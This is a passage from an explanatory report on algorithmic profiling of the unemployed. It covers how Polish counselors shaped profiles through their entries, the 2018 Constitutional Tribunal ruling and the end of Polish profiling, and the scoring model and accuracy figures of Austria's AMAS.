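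Counselors differed in how they understood their role in the decision. Niklas, a lawyer who worked on an early report about the system, found that some clerks treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, while others used the profile as one element of a wider diagnosis. Individuals in the 2022 study also differed on responsibility for decisions. A counselor who accepted the computed profile could blame a bad outcome on the formula, while one who replaced it had committed to a different judgment and left a written reason that might later look foolish. These differences would help explain why about half of all counselors had changed a profile and the other half never had, though all used the same software under the same law.

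### Did counselors simply agree with the software?

These obstacles matter less if counselors seldom wanted to change a profile. Some evidence suggests that many were content with the profiles people were given. The job-office staff who helped to design the questionnaire thought people in Profile III should be refused regular programmes. The counselor who was glad to spend less time on such people evidently did not want to move them to another profile. When Flaszyńska surveyed job offices in January 2020, six months after profiling ended, one reported that it had recreated the old groups under its own letters: A for Profile I, B and C for Profile II, and D for Profile III.

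Another reason to expect few overrides is that nearly two thirds of the unemployed were already in Profile II. A counselor who thought the formula absurd might still have had no practical reason to change that result. Counselors might therefore have wanted an override in only a minority of cases, and the override rate among those cases must have been higher than the overall rate.

But the system drew too much criticism for agreement to be the main explanation. In the ministry's 2016 survey of job offices, 44.6 per cent said that profiling did not help them direct support better, and another 21.4 per cent found it hard to say whether it was useful, so at most about a third viewed it favourably. Four fifths wanted the rules changed, and 54.1 per cent considered the system too inflexible because the closed list of permitted help sometimes prevented them from acting effectively. The Supreme Audit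 Office found that in most of the offices it inspected, jobseekers had trouble understanding some questions and staff were unsure how to interpret the suggested answers. It warned that this could lead to the wrong profile.

These were the views of offices, and whoever filled in the ministry's form may not have been a counselor. Much of the criticism was also about the help attached to each profile rather than the sorting. Someone could agree that a client was far from the labour market and still think it senseless to deny them a course. However, that would be a reason to use the override, since moving the client to Profile II would have opened up the missing programmes. So if an office complained about the closed list but still left people in Profile III, that isn't evidence that it agreed with the result.

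Most counselors in the survey of 190 offices also said they regularly heard answers that fitted none of the options. Not every poor fit would have changed the profile, but a counselor who had ticked an answer the jobseeker did not give had reason to doubt the total. The 2022 study describes counselors as critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it, and the ministry had also noticed that reluctance.

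Automation bias is harder to rule out. People can complain about a tool in general and still defer to it in a particular case, especially after a four-minute interview. Researchers cannot tell from interviews and office statistics how often counselors privately preferred another profile but kept the computed one. To find out, they would have had to ask counselors to choose a profile before the software displayed one, much as researchers in the Swiss trial did with forecasts of unemployment.

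Counselors probably agreed with many of the profiles, had no practical reason to dispute many others, and kept quiet about an unknown number that they thought were wrong. Some who disagreed also had an easier option than changing the profile. The 2022 study found that counselors worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it, and the simplest way to do so was to change an answer.

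## How Polish counselors steered results through the answers they entered

The override count includes only cases in which a counselor rejected the result the software had calculated. By then, the counselor had already chosen an answer to each of the sixteen interview questions, and the software had accepted those answers without showing a warning or requiring reasons. The tool could not work without these judgments, but no log recorded them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue in their 2018 article that counselors kept meaningful discretion at this stage.

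The article draws on interviews with job-office staff and jobseekers, so it shows what some counselors did but not how many. The 2019 survey by Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, which covered one randomly chosen counselor in each of 190 offices, provides some of those numbers. Both sources rely largely on what counselors said about their own work.

### Choices during the interview

A counselor first had to decide whether and how to introduce the interview. The jobseeker who had not heard of the three profiles said that the counselor "just caught me off guard" and started asking questions. People who know that their answers will affect their access to training are likely to think harder about them, and perhaps to choose them strategically, but people who take the questions for small talk have no reason to.

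The software required an answer to every question but could not check that the counselor had asked it, so counselors could also skip questions. Some did this when they thought they already knew the answer. A counselor might see several refused job offers in a person's record, conclude that the person did not want to work, and tick the answers accordingly. But the person might have had good reasons for refusing, or their situation might have changed since. The software also took refused offers directly from the record, so skipping questions could penalise the person twice for the same refusals. Counselors had less than 20 seconds for each question, which made skipping tempting, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that they did it often.

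When counselors did ask the questions, they often reworded them. In the survey, 82 per cent of counselors said they did so in at least half of their interviews, and 62 per cent said they changed the order that often. Every counselor surveyed helped jobseekers understand the questions at least sometimes, and 45 per cent always did. Much of this was necessary because the official wording was vague and bureaucratic, but explaining a question can also suggest an answer. When discussing the question about what people could do to improve their chances, one experienced counselor said, "Here we need to steer".

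A counselor who only read that question aloud as written might get a shrug, which could lead to an 8-point penalty for the jobseeker. Another might ask whether the person would work shifts or part time, and a yes to either would avoid the penalty. Jobseekers couldn't choose the most convenient answer because the list was hidden from them, but counselors still could.

Finally, the counselor had to fit what the person said to an option on the list, which was difficult when the answer came with a condition. People said they would commute three hours a day or move abroad if the pay was high enough, and the counselor had to decide whether that counted as willingness. The question about taking a minimum-wage job did offer "under certain conditions" as an answer, which added one point to the score. The 52-year-old woman in the earlier example had 59 points before she answered it. If she said "yes,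 if it's not too far", a counselor who recorded the answer as conditional would put her in Profile III, while one who recorded it as "yes" would leave her in Profile II, where she could still apply for training.

Some jobseekers also had more than one true answer to a question. The questionnaire asked for the main reason for registering, and many people presumably wanted both health insurance, which scored 4 points, and help finding a job, which scored 0. If the person didn't say which mattered more, the counselor had to decide.

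### How counselors recorded homelessness

One question asked jobseekers what made it difficult for them to take up work. It had 22 possible answers according to the 2018 article, and 23 according to the later study. They included poor education, health restrictions, childcare, low pay, too much competition and not being convinced of the need to work. Homelessness was not on the list, although people had mentioned it in the pilot. The designers had dropped the option "other", probably because the software could not process it automatically, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues.

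Counselors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska about three ways of dealing with the gap:

- **Tick the nearest answer.** One counselor chose "too much competition" if the main problem seemed to be that employers did not want someone without a registered address. If the problem was personal hygiene, the counselor chose a lack of job-search and self-presentation skills.
- **Find another problem that is on the list.** A counselor in a different office asked whether something else was connected with the homelessness, such as poor health or a lack of conviction about needing to work, and recorded that.
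- **Decide on the profile directly.** Some counselors made sure that a homeless person ended up in Profile III as "distant from the labour market", whatever the score.

The software accepted the nearest answer, but the resulting record was misleading, because a man whom employers reject for having no address has a different problem from a man with many rivals for a job. Looking for a related problem at least made counselors ask more questions, which might have uncovered a real illness, but it could also have led them to record a housing problem as a bad attitude.

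Putting the person in Profile III was the most drastic response, because it closed off nearly every programme to someone who might have badly needed one. The counselors' stated reason was distance from the labour market, but the placement may also have helped some people keep their health insurance. Profile III let them do so without having to look for work, which could be worth more to someone sleeping rough than the right to apply for a course. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), a report on automated welfare systems in Poland, lists homeless people among the groups that often have no public health insurance. Counselors could have assigned Profile III through an override or by ticking enough high-scoring answers, but only an override would have appeared in the statistics.

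The formula gave the same result for the same entries, but two counselors could make different entries for the same homeless person.

### Changing one answer

The 35-year-old graduate in the earlier example had 24 points, which put her just inside Profile II. Seven of those points came from the answer that the agency should find her work. In their 2020 article, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska list two other answers that would have added no points: that she had a chance but needed the agency's support, or that she had a good chance on her own.

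If the woman says, "I don't think I'll find anything by myself, so I hope you have something," a counselor could reasonably enter either the 7-point answer or the one about needing support.

| Answer entered | Points if "the agency should find me work" | Points if "I have a chance, but need support" |
|---|---|---|
| Sex: woman | 1 | 1 |
| Registered mainly for health insurance | 4 | 4 |
| Would not register if otherwise insured | 4 | 4 |
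| Cannot tell when she could start work | 8 | 8 |
| Chance of finding work on her own | 7 | 0 |
| **Total** | **24** | **17** |
| **Proposed profile** | **II** | **I** |

With the second answer, her total falls below the 22-point limit and the software proposes Profile I. The counselor accepts it, so does not have to log an override or write a justification.

Interpreting a jobseeker's answer more generously did not necessarily help her. If it put her in Profile I, she could get training or a subsidised job only as a "justified" exception, so a counselor who wanted to send her on a course would have had an easier time with the harsher answer. For someone with 60 points, the more generous answer helped because it opened up the programmes of Profile II. To steer the result in a jobseeker's favour, a counselor therefore needed some idea of how many points the person already had.

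Changing one answer could change the profile only of people whose scores were near a cutoff. Replacing this 7-point answer with a zero moved people from Profile II to Profile I only if they started with 23 to 29 points, and from Profile III to Profile II only if they started with 60 to 66. To get someone with 90 points into Profile II, a counselor would have had to change at least four answers, since no answer was worth more than 8 points, and it is difficult to call that many changes interpretation.

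### Deliberate workarounds

Some counselors went beyond interpretation. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) discuss workarounds as a difference between individual counselors, which suggests that the practice was not universal. HIIG and GISWatch both report that some clerks adjusted the profile to what the jobseeker expected. GISWatch cites a 2019 bill to amend the employment statute, so the practice was known by then. Neither account explains how the clerks did it, but overrides were so rare that if such adjustments were at all common, counselors must have made many of them through the answers they entered.

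In the 2019 survey, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked counselors what they did when a computed profile seemed wrong. Eighteen per cent said they always corrected it and 40 per cent said they mostly did. Another 9 per cent corrected it about half the time, 24 per cent mostly left it alone and 9 per cent never changed it. A majority therefore claimed to correct most of the profiles they thought were wrong, although the known override rates are tiny.

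Several explanations are possible. Overrides probably became more common after the first months, and people tend to describe their own work favourably. Counselors may also have rarely thought a profile was wrong, perhaps because they had already shaped the answers and so got a profile they agreed with. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the last would explain how counselors could criticise the formula and answer the survey honestly, yet almost never appear in the override statistics.

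Changing an answer was also less trouble than overriding the profile. The ministry tried to encourage overrides in late 2014 by adding a list of standard justifications, which presumably saved some typing. But an override was still recorded, while a changed answer left no trace because the questionnaire stored the option the counselor ticked, not what the jobseeker had said. Even without the secret table of points, counselors probably had a fair idea after a few hundred interviews of which answers pushed people towards Profile III.

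### Jobseekers adapted their answers too

Jobseekers also had reason to shape their answers to sound keen, because officials could strike them off the register. The ministry's pilot report recorded signs that people were saying what they thought officials wanted to hear. GISWatch writes that many unemployed people tried to game the system and that some submitted formal complaints.

Sounding keen was risky for jobseekers who did not know the points. It could keep the 52-year-old in Profile II, but it could also move the graduate to Profile I and lose her the course she wanted. People who wanted the office to leave them alone could influence the result more easily, because gloomy answers all moved it in the same direction. The ministry therefore had some reason to fear manipulation. But keeping the points secret did not stop counselors from manipulating the result, and it prevented honest jobseekers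 from noticing when an answer had hurt them.

Even a jobseeker who had studied the leaked questionnaire and knew what to say had less influence on the result than the counselor, who decided which of the questionnaire's options matched each answer.

### Flexibility without a record

There is a good case for giving counselors discretion over the answers they entered, since a fixed list could not describe everyone. A counselor who explained a confusing question to someone with little schooling probably got a truer answer than one who only repeated it. By treating the 52-year-old's conditional answer as a yes, a counselor could keep that person eligible for training without writing a justification or asking a manager to approve an exception. Counselors had this power in every interview, even in offices where nobody dared to use an override, so they influenced profiling despite the low override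 rate.

But counselors could also use this power against jobseekers, who had little protection. Jobseekers did not see which answers the counselor ticked, so they could not correct a misunderstanding, and they had no right to appeal against the profile. A counselor who overrode a profile at least made an identifiable decision and gave a reason for it. To complain formally about a steered profile, a jobseeker would have had to show that the counselor had misreported a conversation of a few minutes, without knowing what the counselor had entered.

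Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska add the legal objection that discretion normally operates between legal rules, against which a court or a superior can check a decision. In Polish profiling, no legal rule covered how to classify a homeless person or a conditional yes, and the regulation's list of factors was too general to settle such cases. Ministry guidance could have filled part of this gap, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found no uniform instructions for answers missing from the list, so counselors each developed their own method.

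I think the objections are stronger, because whether counselors' discretion over the answers they entered helped or harmed a jobseeker depended on which counselor that person got, and nobody could check afterwards. This discretion also hid the formula's faults from the officials who could have fixed them, since the ministry saw only an accepted profile when a counselor corrected the result by changing an answer. The few overrides that officials did receive contributed to a change in how they set the boundaries between profiles.

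## What the Constitutional Tribunal struck down in 2018, and how profiling ended

The Panoptykon Foundation, Poland's leading digital rights organisation, objected to profiling in its opinion on the draft regulation (Panoptykon 2014). It argued that profiling intruded on people's control over information about themselves and so had to meet the constitution's conditions for restricting rights. The state's data protection inspector (GIODO) and some of parliament's own experts also thought the bill was too general. A deputy labour minister replied that the ministry would be profiling services, not people, and that job offices already collected the same data. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal, which reviews whether Polish laws comply with the constitution, largely agreed with the critics about the data but rejected their argument that jobseekers needed a separate right of appeal.

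### The lawsuit over the points

Panoptykon got the list of questions by asking the ministry for it. The staff handbook became public when the news site Dziennik Internautów published a copy, and the ministry never denied that it was genuine. The handbook listed the possible answers but not the points for each one. In July 2015 Panoptykon sent the ministry a table of the questions and answers with an empty column for the points, and also asked for the boundaries between the profiles.

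The ministry told Panoptykon when the software had gone into use but said that the points and boundaries were not public information. It had already told parliament that jobseekers would learn the right answers if they could read the questionnaire. Panoptykon took the minister to Warsaw's administrative court, the Wojewódzki Sąd Administracyjny w Warszawie, for failing to act on its request. It argued that freedom-of-information law covered the way authorities handled people's cases, and that the points determined what help a person could get. Of 104 randomly chosen job offices that had sent Panoptykon information, 40 had started neither the main programme for Profile III nor any special programme, so a few extra points could leave a jobseeker there with no help at all.

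On 5 April 2016 the court gave the minister 14 days from receipt of the final judgment to deal with the parts of the request the ministry had refused. It did not consider the ministry's inaction a gross breach of the law, and it awarded Panoptykon 100 zlotys in costs. The scoring rules came out after this ruling, as HIIG notes, but the lawsuit did not reveal how officials had chosen the points. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, researchers learned about the fixed shares for each profile only because the ministry later changed its position and gave them internal presentations and statistical reports.

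### The Ombudsman's two complaints

Poland's Ombudsman, who defends citizens' rights against the state, can ask the Tribunal to review a law without waiting for an individual case. Irena Lipowicz, who held the office when profiling began, wrote to the labour minister in December 2014 and again in March 2015. In the second letter, *Do MPiPS ws. ochrony danych osobowych podczas profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnych*, she praised the aims of the reform but questioned how it protected privacy. Her successor, Adam Bodnar, applied to the Tribunal in December 2016. GISWatch credits Panoptykon's campaign with persuading him to apply.

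Bodnar (2016), in *Wniosek Rzecznika Praw Obywatelskich*, also approved of dividing help by profile and saw an urgent need to manage it more effectively. His two complaints were that jobseekers had no adequate way to challenge a profile and that the rules on their personal data came from a minister, not parliament. The Tribunal ruled unanimously at a closed sitting on 6 June 2018 (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed K 53/16*, 2018).

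| Article of the constitution | In plain words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 45(1) | Everyone may have their case heard fairly by an independent court | No breach |
| 78 | People may appeal against a first decision, unless a statute makes an exception | No breach |
| 51(1) | The state may make people disclose information about themselves only under a statute | Breach |
| 51(5) | A statute must set the principles and procedure for collecting and sharing such information | Breach |
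| 31(3) | Only a statute may limit constitutional rights, and only where necessary for one of the listed reasons | Breach, together with Article 51 |
| 92(1) | A minister may issue a regulation only if a statute defines its subject and gives guidelines for its content | Breach |
| 47 | Everyone has a right to a private life | No ruling, because Article 51 covered the point more precisely |

The labour minister told the Tribunal that the whole system was constitutional. The Sejm (the lower house of parliament) and the Prosecutor General saw no need to let jobseekers appeal their profiles, but conceded that parliament had left too much to the minister. GIODO agreed with the Ombudsman about the data.

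### Why the judges accepted the lack of an appeal

Bodnar's argument started from the fact that a profile could deny someone a form of help that the office was offering to other people. Jobseekers might have been able to challenge a profile under the general rules on complaints against officials. They would first have had to ask the office in writing, within 14 days, to put the matter right, and could then have gone to court. But counselors gave no reasons for an ordinary profile, so the judges would have had little to examine.

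The minister answered that courts were not suited to reviewing an interview. The interview was not recorded, so an appeal body would in effect have had to profile the person again. The minister also argued that help from a job office was voluntary and that jobseekers could always ask for a new profile.

The full Polish reasoning, Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), supports the minister's conclusion but not every argument for it. The minister, the Sejm and the Prosecutor General had all called profiling a technical act, like entering a name in a register. The Tribunal accepted this description only for collecting the answers. Turning the answers into points and a profile meant assessing the person, the part that mattered most to jobseekers.

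Even so, the judges held that a profile was not a "case" under Article 45 or a "decision" under Article 78. It ruled out some kinds of help but did not entitle anyone to the rest, so it was a step towards a decision. The constitution requires the state to run programmes against unemployment, but it gives no individual a claim to a particular one. Anyone later refused help or struck off the register could challenge that decision and have the profile examined then. Parliament could reasonably prefer this to a separate appeal, which would have made job offices slower and more expensive to run.

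### Two disputes in Poznań

The Tribunal found only two published administrative court rulings on profiling disputes, both from Poznań. In the first, from October 2015, a man complained that his counselor had fitted his answers to the computer's options at will and pressed him to accept the result. He said the profile was not his "because the answers are not mine but the employee's". He then refused to draw up an action plan, and the office removed him from the register.

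The man complained about the discretion that counselors had when they entered answers, and he lost. The court had a printout of his questionnaire and a recording of the interview, and it concluded that he had persistently refused to answer questions and had obstructed the profiling. It could assess his complaint only because this interview, unusually, had left more evidence than the ticked options. The minister later argued that such conversations left nothing to review.

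In the second case, a woman applied for a grant to continue her education. The office refused because it had put her in Profile III four months earlier, and only Profile II included the grant. In September 2016 the court overturned both the refusal and the appeal decision upholding it. It held that profiling "cannot be automated" and should not depend only on a one-off survey. Officials had to keep the profile up to date. The court told them to profile the woman again through a full assessment of her needs and abilities, then reconsider the grant.

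This ruling came closer than the Tribunal's judgment to setting a standard for counselors. A counselor who only accepted the software's proposal would not have met that standard. But the ruling applied to one woman's grant and came almost two and a half years after profiling began. The override figures show no sign that it changed what counselors did elsewhere.

The Tribunal relied on the Poznań rulings as evidence that courts could review profiles, but admitted that the remedies were flawed. A jobseeker had to either wait for a later decision or ask for a new profile without any clear legal right to one. This is a serious weakness, because someone whose counselor said that Profile III ruled out a course might never apply for it, and would then have no refusal to challenge in court. The two people in the Poznań cases got a hearing only after one had lost his registration and the other had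 lost her grant.

### Why the data rules belonged in a statute

The Tribunal struck down Article 34a(3c) of the employment statute, which was one sentence long. It authorised the labour minister to determine how offices should assign profiles and what they should do under each one, with the aim of improving jobseekers' chances. The minister used it to issue the 2014 regulation on profiling.

The constitution lets ministers fill in technical details by regulation, without a debate or vote in parliament, but the Tribunal held that parliament itself had to decide what personal information the state could demand and how officials could use it. The employment statute covered only who took part in profiling, when it took place and what help followed. It did not specify which data counselors could collect, how the software converted the data into points, or how a jobseeker could have the data corrected.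 Jobseekers learned the questions during the interview.

The judges also doubted whether members of parliament had known what they were authorising. The draft regulation members received with the bill in November 2013 was very different from the version the ministry sent out for consultation at the end of December, which became the basis of the final text. The Tribunal found no sign in the parliamentary records that members had seen this later version.

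The minister defended the provision by saying that job offices needed the data to help people and had been collecting it for years. The Tribunal replied that Article 31(3) did not allow the state to limit a right for the sake of efficiency. Long practice would not have made the provision constitutional either, and the minister's claim about it was only partly true. Job offices had long recorded facts such as education and work history, but most of the questions about readiness were new.

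The statute also failed to give the minister adequate guidelines for the content of the regulation, as Article 92 requires. The only guideline was to improve jobseekers' chances, which was the purpose of the whole statute and so ruled out almost nothing. The judges pointed out that this left unclear whether the minister could add questions about appearance, origin, race or religion, which also affect a person's chances with many employers.

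The regulation lost its legal force along with the provision that authorised it. To avoid interrupting help for the unemployed, the Tribunal kept the provision in force for 12 months after the judgment was officially published on 14 June 2018. Job offices could keep profiling during that time, and decisions they had already made remained valid.

### What the Tribunal said about counselors

The Tribunal did not rule against profiling itself. Bodnar had not asked it to review the extra point for women or the penalty for wanting health insurance, and it ruled on neither. The outcome also did not depend on whether counselors really made the decisions.

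The Tribunal's full reasoning does describe the counselors' role, however. The Tribunal found no complete or current data on how often counselors changed a profile, and cited figures from 35 job offices that Niklas had published for Panoptykon in February 2015. At some offices, counselors changed profiles fairly often on their own initiative. Other offices almost never changed them, or did so only if the jobseeker applied in writing. Offices with similar numbers of unemployed people differed considerably, which suggests that overrides depended on local practice as well as on the national obstacles of workload and software.

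The counselor's power also had a weak legal basis, because it came from the handbook, an unpublished internal ministry document without the force of law. The Tribunal listed the power to set a different profile by hand among the matters missing from the statute. It did not object to how seldom counselors used that power.

On the same day, the judges sent parliament and the minister a list of gaps that they could not address in the judgment itself. Their order, Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt S 3/18* (2018), notes that the profiling rules left open whether the computer's result was final or an employee could correct it. The judges wrote that parliament had to settle this by statute because a fully automated system would need extra safeguards.

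Polish law already included such safeguards. Until 24 May 2018, it prohibited final decisions about a person based solely on computer processing, with exceptions for contracts and for laws that protected the person's interests (Kuba and Staszewska, *Profilowanie pomocy dla bezrobotnych*, 2022). Article 22 of the GDPR applied from the next day, less than two weeks before the judgment. GIODO had warned the Tribunal that the employment statute did not rule out purely automatic profiles and contained no suitable protections.

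The Tribunal judged only the written rules, so parliament could have satisfied the ruling on this point by putting the override into the statute, even if counselors had kept using it as rarely as before. The judges did not decide whether the Polish system was automated in practice. That would have required them to ask whether a counselor who accepts nearly every profile after an interview of a few minutes is making a decision, a question that Austrian courts later faced.

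The judges were harsher about consent. Jobseekers who refused profiling lost their registration, even though they were told little about what would happen to their data. In the judges' view, the rules treated people as objects and severely punished those who refused. The judges also criticised the lack of a time limit for keeping the data and the lack of clear rules for requesting a different profile.

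### Why the government gave up profiling

The Sejm had told the Tribunal that it considered profiling indispensable. Parliament could have responded to the judgment by moving the list of data into the statute and adding proper rules on its use. Officials could then have kept much of the questionnaire and the points. As Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out, this change would have removed the procedural defect but not the differences between the law and the formula.

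The government decided to drop profiling. Its reasons for the repeal bill, the Sejm's *Uzasadnienie*, first explain that offices could not assign profiles once the regulation had lapsed. They then cite the official evaluation of the 2014 reform, which included a spring 2016 survey in which four fifths of job offices wanted the rules changed. The ministry had known about this discontent for two years before the judgment. It had announced amendments several times, and by January 2017 a newspaper was reporting the end of compulsory profiling, but the Tribunal found no published draft. The survey helps explain why the ministry did not try to keep profiling, but only the judgment set a deadline.

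The government also cited an audit of employment services by the Supreme Audit Office. The auditors concluded that compulsory profiling had largely prevented offices from treating jobseekers as individuals, and that people therefore did not have equal access to help. They attributed the shortage of special programmes for Profile III to local councils' lack of interest in helping to run them.

The auditors criticized the consequences of profiling, which the Tribunal had barely addressed. Overrides could only partly solve this problem, because a counselor could move one person from Profile III to Profile II but could not add a course to Profile III or make a council run a programme. In the same document, the government still described the counselor as making the final decision on the profile.

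### Individual action plans in place of profiles

The government proposed that the repeal take effect on 14 June 2019, the last day before the unconstitutional provision lapsed. Under the bill, job offices could offer any unemployed person every form of help in the statute. The individual action plan became the main tool for deciding what to offer. Counselors had to adapt it to the person's education, experience and ability to take a job or start a business, and revise it as circumstances changed.

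They also had to contact each person at least once every 60 days, though telephone, email or post was enough. Some people in Profile III had seen a counselor twice a year, so this could triple their contact. Offices could reopen existing plans and add help that the old profile had excluded.

People who had refused to be profiled gained less from the repeal. They had lost their registration for 120 days the first time they refused, 180 the second and 270 each time after that. The government proposed that anyone still serving such a ban should finish it, and that past refusals should still count towards the length of later bans. It argued that ending bans early would be unfair to people who had already served theirs in full.

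Poland could not drop the word "profiling" entirely, because the draft EU funding rules for 2021 to 2027 made money conditional on "profiling of jobseekers and assessment of their needs". The draft did not define profiling, so the government reasoned that the revised action plans would qualify. An individual plan can assess needs, but it does not sort jobseekers into groups that a ministry can use to ration places.

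The repeal removed a barrier but did not replace it with another allocation rule. In its reasons for the bill, the government did not explain how an office should choose between two suitable applicants for the last place on a course. Job offices again made that choice themselves, much as they had before 2014, and at least one kept its own version of the old groups. In 2025 parliament replaced the 2004 employment statute, which had contained both the profiles and the action plans, with a new act on the labour market and employment services.

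## How the Austrian model estimated a jobseeker's chances

Austria's AMAS used data from the AMS's data warehouse, which combined social insurance records with information jobseekers gave the service when they registered or later. The Vienna research firm Synthesis Forschung built the model for about €237,000 plus tax. The firm's documentation, *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter 2018), lists the variables and outcomes and gives one complete equation, so readers can reproduce part of the calculation.

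### Twelve characteristics and two outcomes

The model used twelve characteristics. Eight were sex, age, citizenship, education, health, care duties, type of occupation and the state of the regional labour market. The other four covered the four years before the person's current registration with the AMS: whether they had worked at least 75 per cent of the time, in how many of those years they had been registered, whether any period of registration had lasted 180 days or more, and what kind of AMS programme they had joined.

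Most of the categories were broad, with three age bands, three citizenship groups (Austria, the rest of the EU, everywhere else) and two types of occupation (production and services). *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System*, a set of AMS training slides (Marte-Huainigg, 2020), explains two of the vaguer variables. Health was a yes-or-no value taken from a field in the person's AMS file. Care duties counted only for women, and childcare could count for 15 years after a birth notice or a claim for childcare benefit.

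For each jobseeker, AMAS estimated the chance of reaching two targets:

- **Short term:** at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months.
- **Long term:** at least 180 days of unsubsidised work in the next two years.

Part-time jobs counted if they carried full social insurance. Jobseekers with a chance above 66 per cent of meeting the short-term target went into the high group, and those with a chance below 25 per cent of meeting the long-term target went into the low group. Everyone else went into the medium group. One of Marte-Huainigg's slides shows a 42-year-old electrical engineer in Salzburg who had been out of work for nine to twelve months. His short-term chance was 25 per cent and his long-term chance was 36 per cent, so he was in the medium group.

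The AMS also set rules that took precedence over the percentages. Anyone with a firm job offer went into the high group. Everyone under 18 went into the medium group, because Austrian law requires them to be in education or training. People under 25 could not be put in the low group.

### From characteristics to a percentage

Logistic regression gives each characteristic a coefficient, a number that raises or lowers the forecast. Adding the coefficients that apply to a person to a constant gives a total, *z*, which can be any number. The logistic formula turns it into a probability between 0 and 1, the IC value:

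IC = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A total of zero gives 50 per cent. To exceed 66 per cent, a person needs a total above about 0.66. Holl and colleagues published these coefficients for the short-term target, for people who had just registered and had complete records for the previous four years:

| Characteristic | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0.10 |
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Age | 30 to 49: −0.13; 50 or over: −0.70 |
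| Citizenship | Other EU country: +0.16; non-EU: −0.05 |
| Education | Apprenticeship or vocational school: +0.28; upper-secondary diploma or degree: +0.01 |
| Care duties (women only) | −0.15 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Production occupation | +0.17 |
| Regional labour market | Type 2: −0.34; type 3: −0.18; type 4: −0.83; type 5: −0.82 |
| Worked less than 75% of the past four years | −0.74 |
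| Years with a spell on the AMS's books | One: +0.65; two: +1.19; three or four: +1.98 |
| A spell of 180 days or more | −0.80 |
| Earlier AMS programme | Support: −0.57; training: −0.21; subsidised job: −0.43 |

If none of the coefficients apply to a person, their total is 0.10 and their chance is 52 per cent. This base group consists of Austrian men under 30 with no more than compulsory schooling, who work in services, live in the most favourable type of region and have not been unemployed before.

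Some of the coefficients are surprising. A completed apprenticeship raises the base group's chance to 59 per cent, but a university degree raises it only to 53. Unemployment spells in three or four of the past four years raise the total to 2.08 and the chance to 89 per cent. One likely reason is seasonal work, because a waiter whose hotel closes every autumn usually has a job again by winter. The short-term target measures a quick return to work, however unstable the job.

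### A worked prediction

One example is a 35-year-old Austrian woman with a young child. She is healthy, completed an apprenticeship and works in an office. She lives in a type 3 region and was employed for most of the past four years, with one short spell of unemployment. The table compares her with a woman who has no care duties and with a man, both otherwise identical to her.

| | Woman with care duties | Woman without care duties | Man |
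|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sex | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Apprenticeship | +0.28 | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| Care duties | −0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Type 3 region | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| One year with a spell | +0.65 | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| **Total (*z*)** | **0.43** | **0.58** | **0.72** |
| **Short-term chance** | **61%** | **64%** | **67%** |

Only the man is in the high group. The two women would almost certainly be in the medium group, since people with such good short-term chances are unlikely to fall below 25 per cent over two years. The man's result would stay the same if he also had a young child.

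The AMS planned to spend most on the medium group, so being in the high group was no advantage to someone who wanted training. The deduction for being a woman therefore improved access to programmes for women it moved from the high group to the medium group. For someone just above the 25 per cent limit, a deduction could reduce access by moving them into the low group.

### One of 96 models

The published equation covered only one situation. Herbert Buchinger, who chaired the AMS's board, described the full set in a letter to Austria's Ombud for Equal Treatment, *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (AMS, 2019). The AMS predicted two outcomes for each of four populations: people with complete records, young people, recent migrants and people with fragmented careers. It recalculated chances at twelve points, from the start of unemployment to its 48th month, which made 96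 models in total (2 × 4 × 12).

The low group depended on the long-term models, so outsiders could not use the equation to work out who would be in it. The digital-rights group epicenter.works asked for the other models. The AMS (2019) replied that documenting them would cost about €4,500, roughly 2 per cent of what it had paid to develop them.

With that reply, the AMS released a more detailed version of the same short-term model. It had 371 terms, most of them for combinations of characteristics. In this version, being a woman adds 0.15 to the base group's total, but being a woman aged 30 to 49 subtracts 0.17 and being a woman in a production occupation subtracts 0.43. With these coefficients, the three people in the example have chances of 57, 58 and 64 per cent. The man drops out of the high group, and the gap between him and the woman without care duties grows from about three percentage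 points to almost six.

The results went into a table of 81,000 possible combinations of characteristics, and everyone with the same combination got the same IC value. According to Marte-Huainigg, only about 30,500 of these combinations occurred in the data, and about 7,700 had more than ten cases. According to the slides shown to staff, the system described how people with similar records had fared in the past and did not describe the individual.

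### What 80 per cent accuracy meant

Holl and colleagues give the figures behind the AMS's claim of 80 to 85 per cent accuracy. For people with complete records at the start of unemployment, there were about 440,000 cases:

| Group | Share of cases | Forecasts that proved right | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 32% | 80% | 28,000 |
| Medium | 64% | No forecast | – |
| Low | 4% | 85% | 2,600 |

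In 28,000 cases in the high group, the person did not get three months' work within seven months, although the AMS would have expected them to manage largely on their own. In 2,600 cases in the low group, the person worked for at least six months in the next two years despite a poor forecast. Someone who registered twice had two cases.

The accuracy figures thus covered little more than a third of new cases. The AMS told epicenter.works that the medium group was the remainder and had no forecast that could be wrong. It had tested other cut-offs and found that forecasts became less reliable towards the middle of the scale, so it set the limits where hit rates were high and left the doubtful cases in the medium group. This was reasonable if the medium group got the most help, since most of the jobseekers with uncertain prospects would then receive it. But the AMS reached its 80 per cent partly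 by leaving the less reliable forecasts out of the count.

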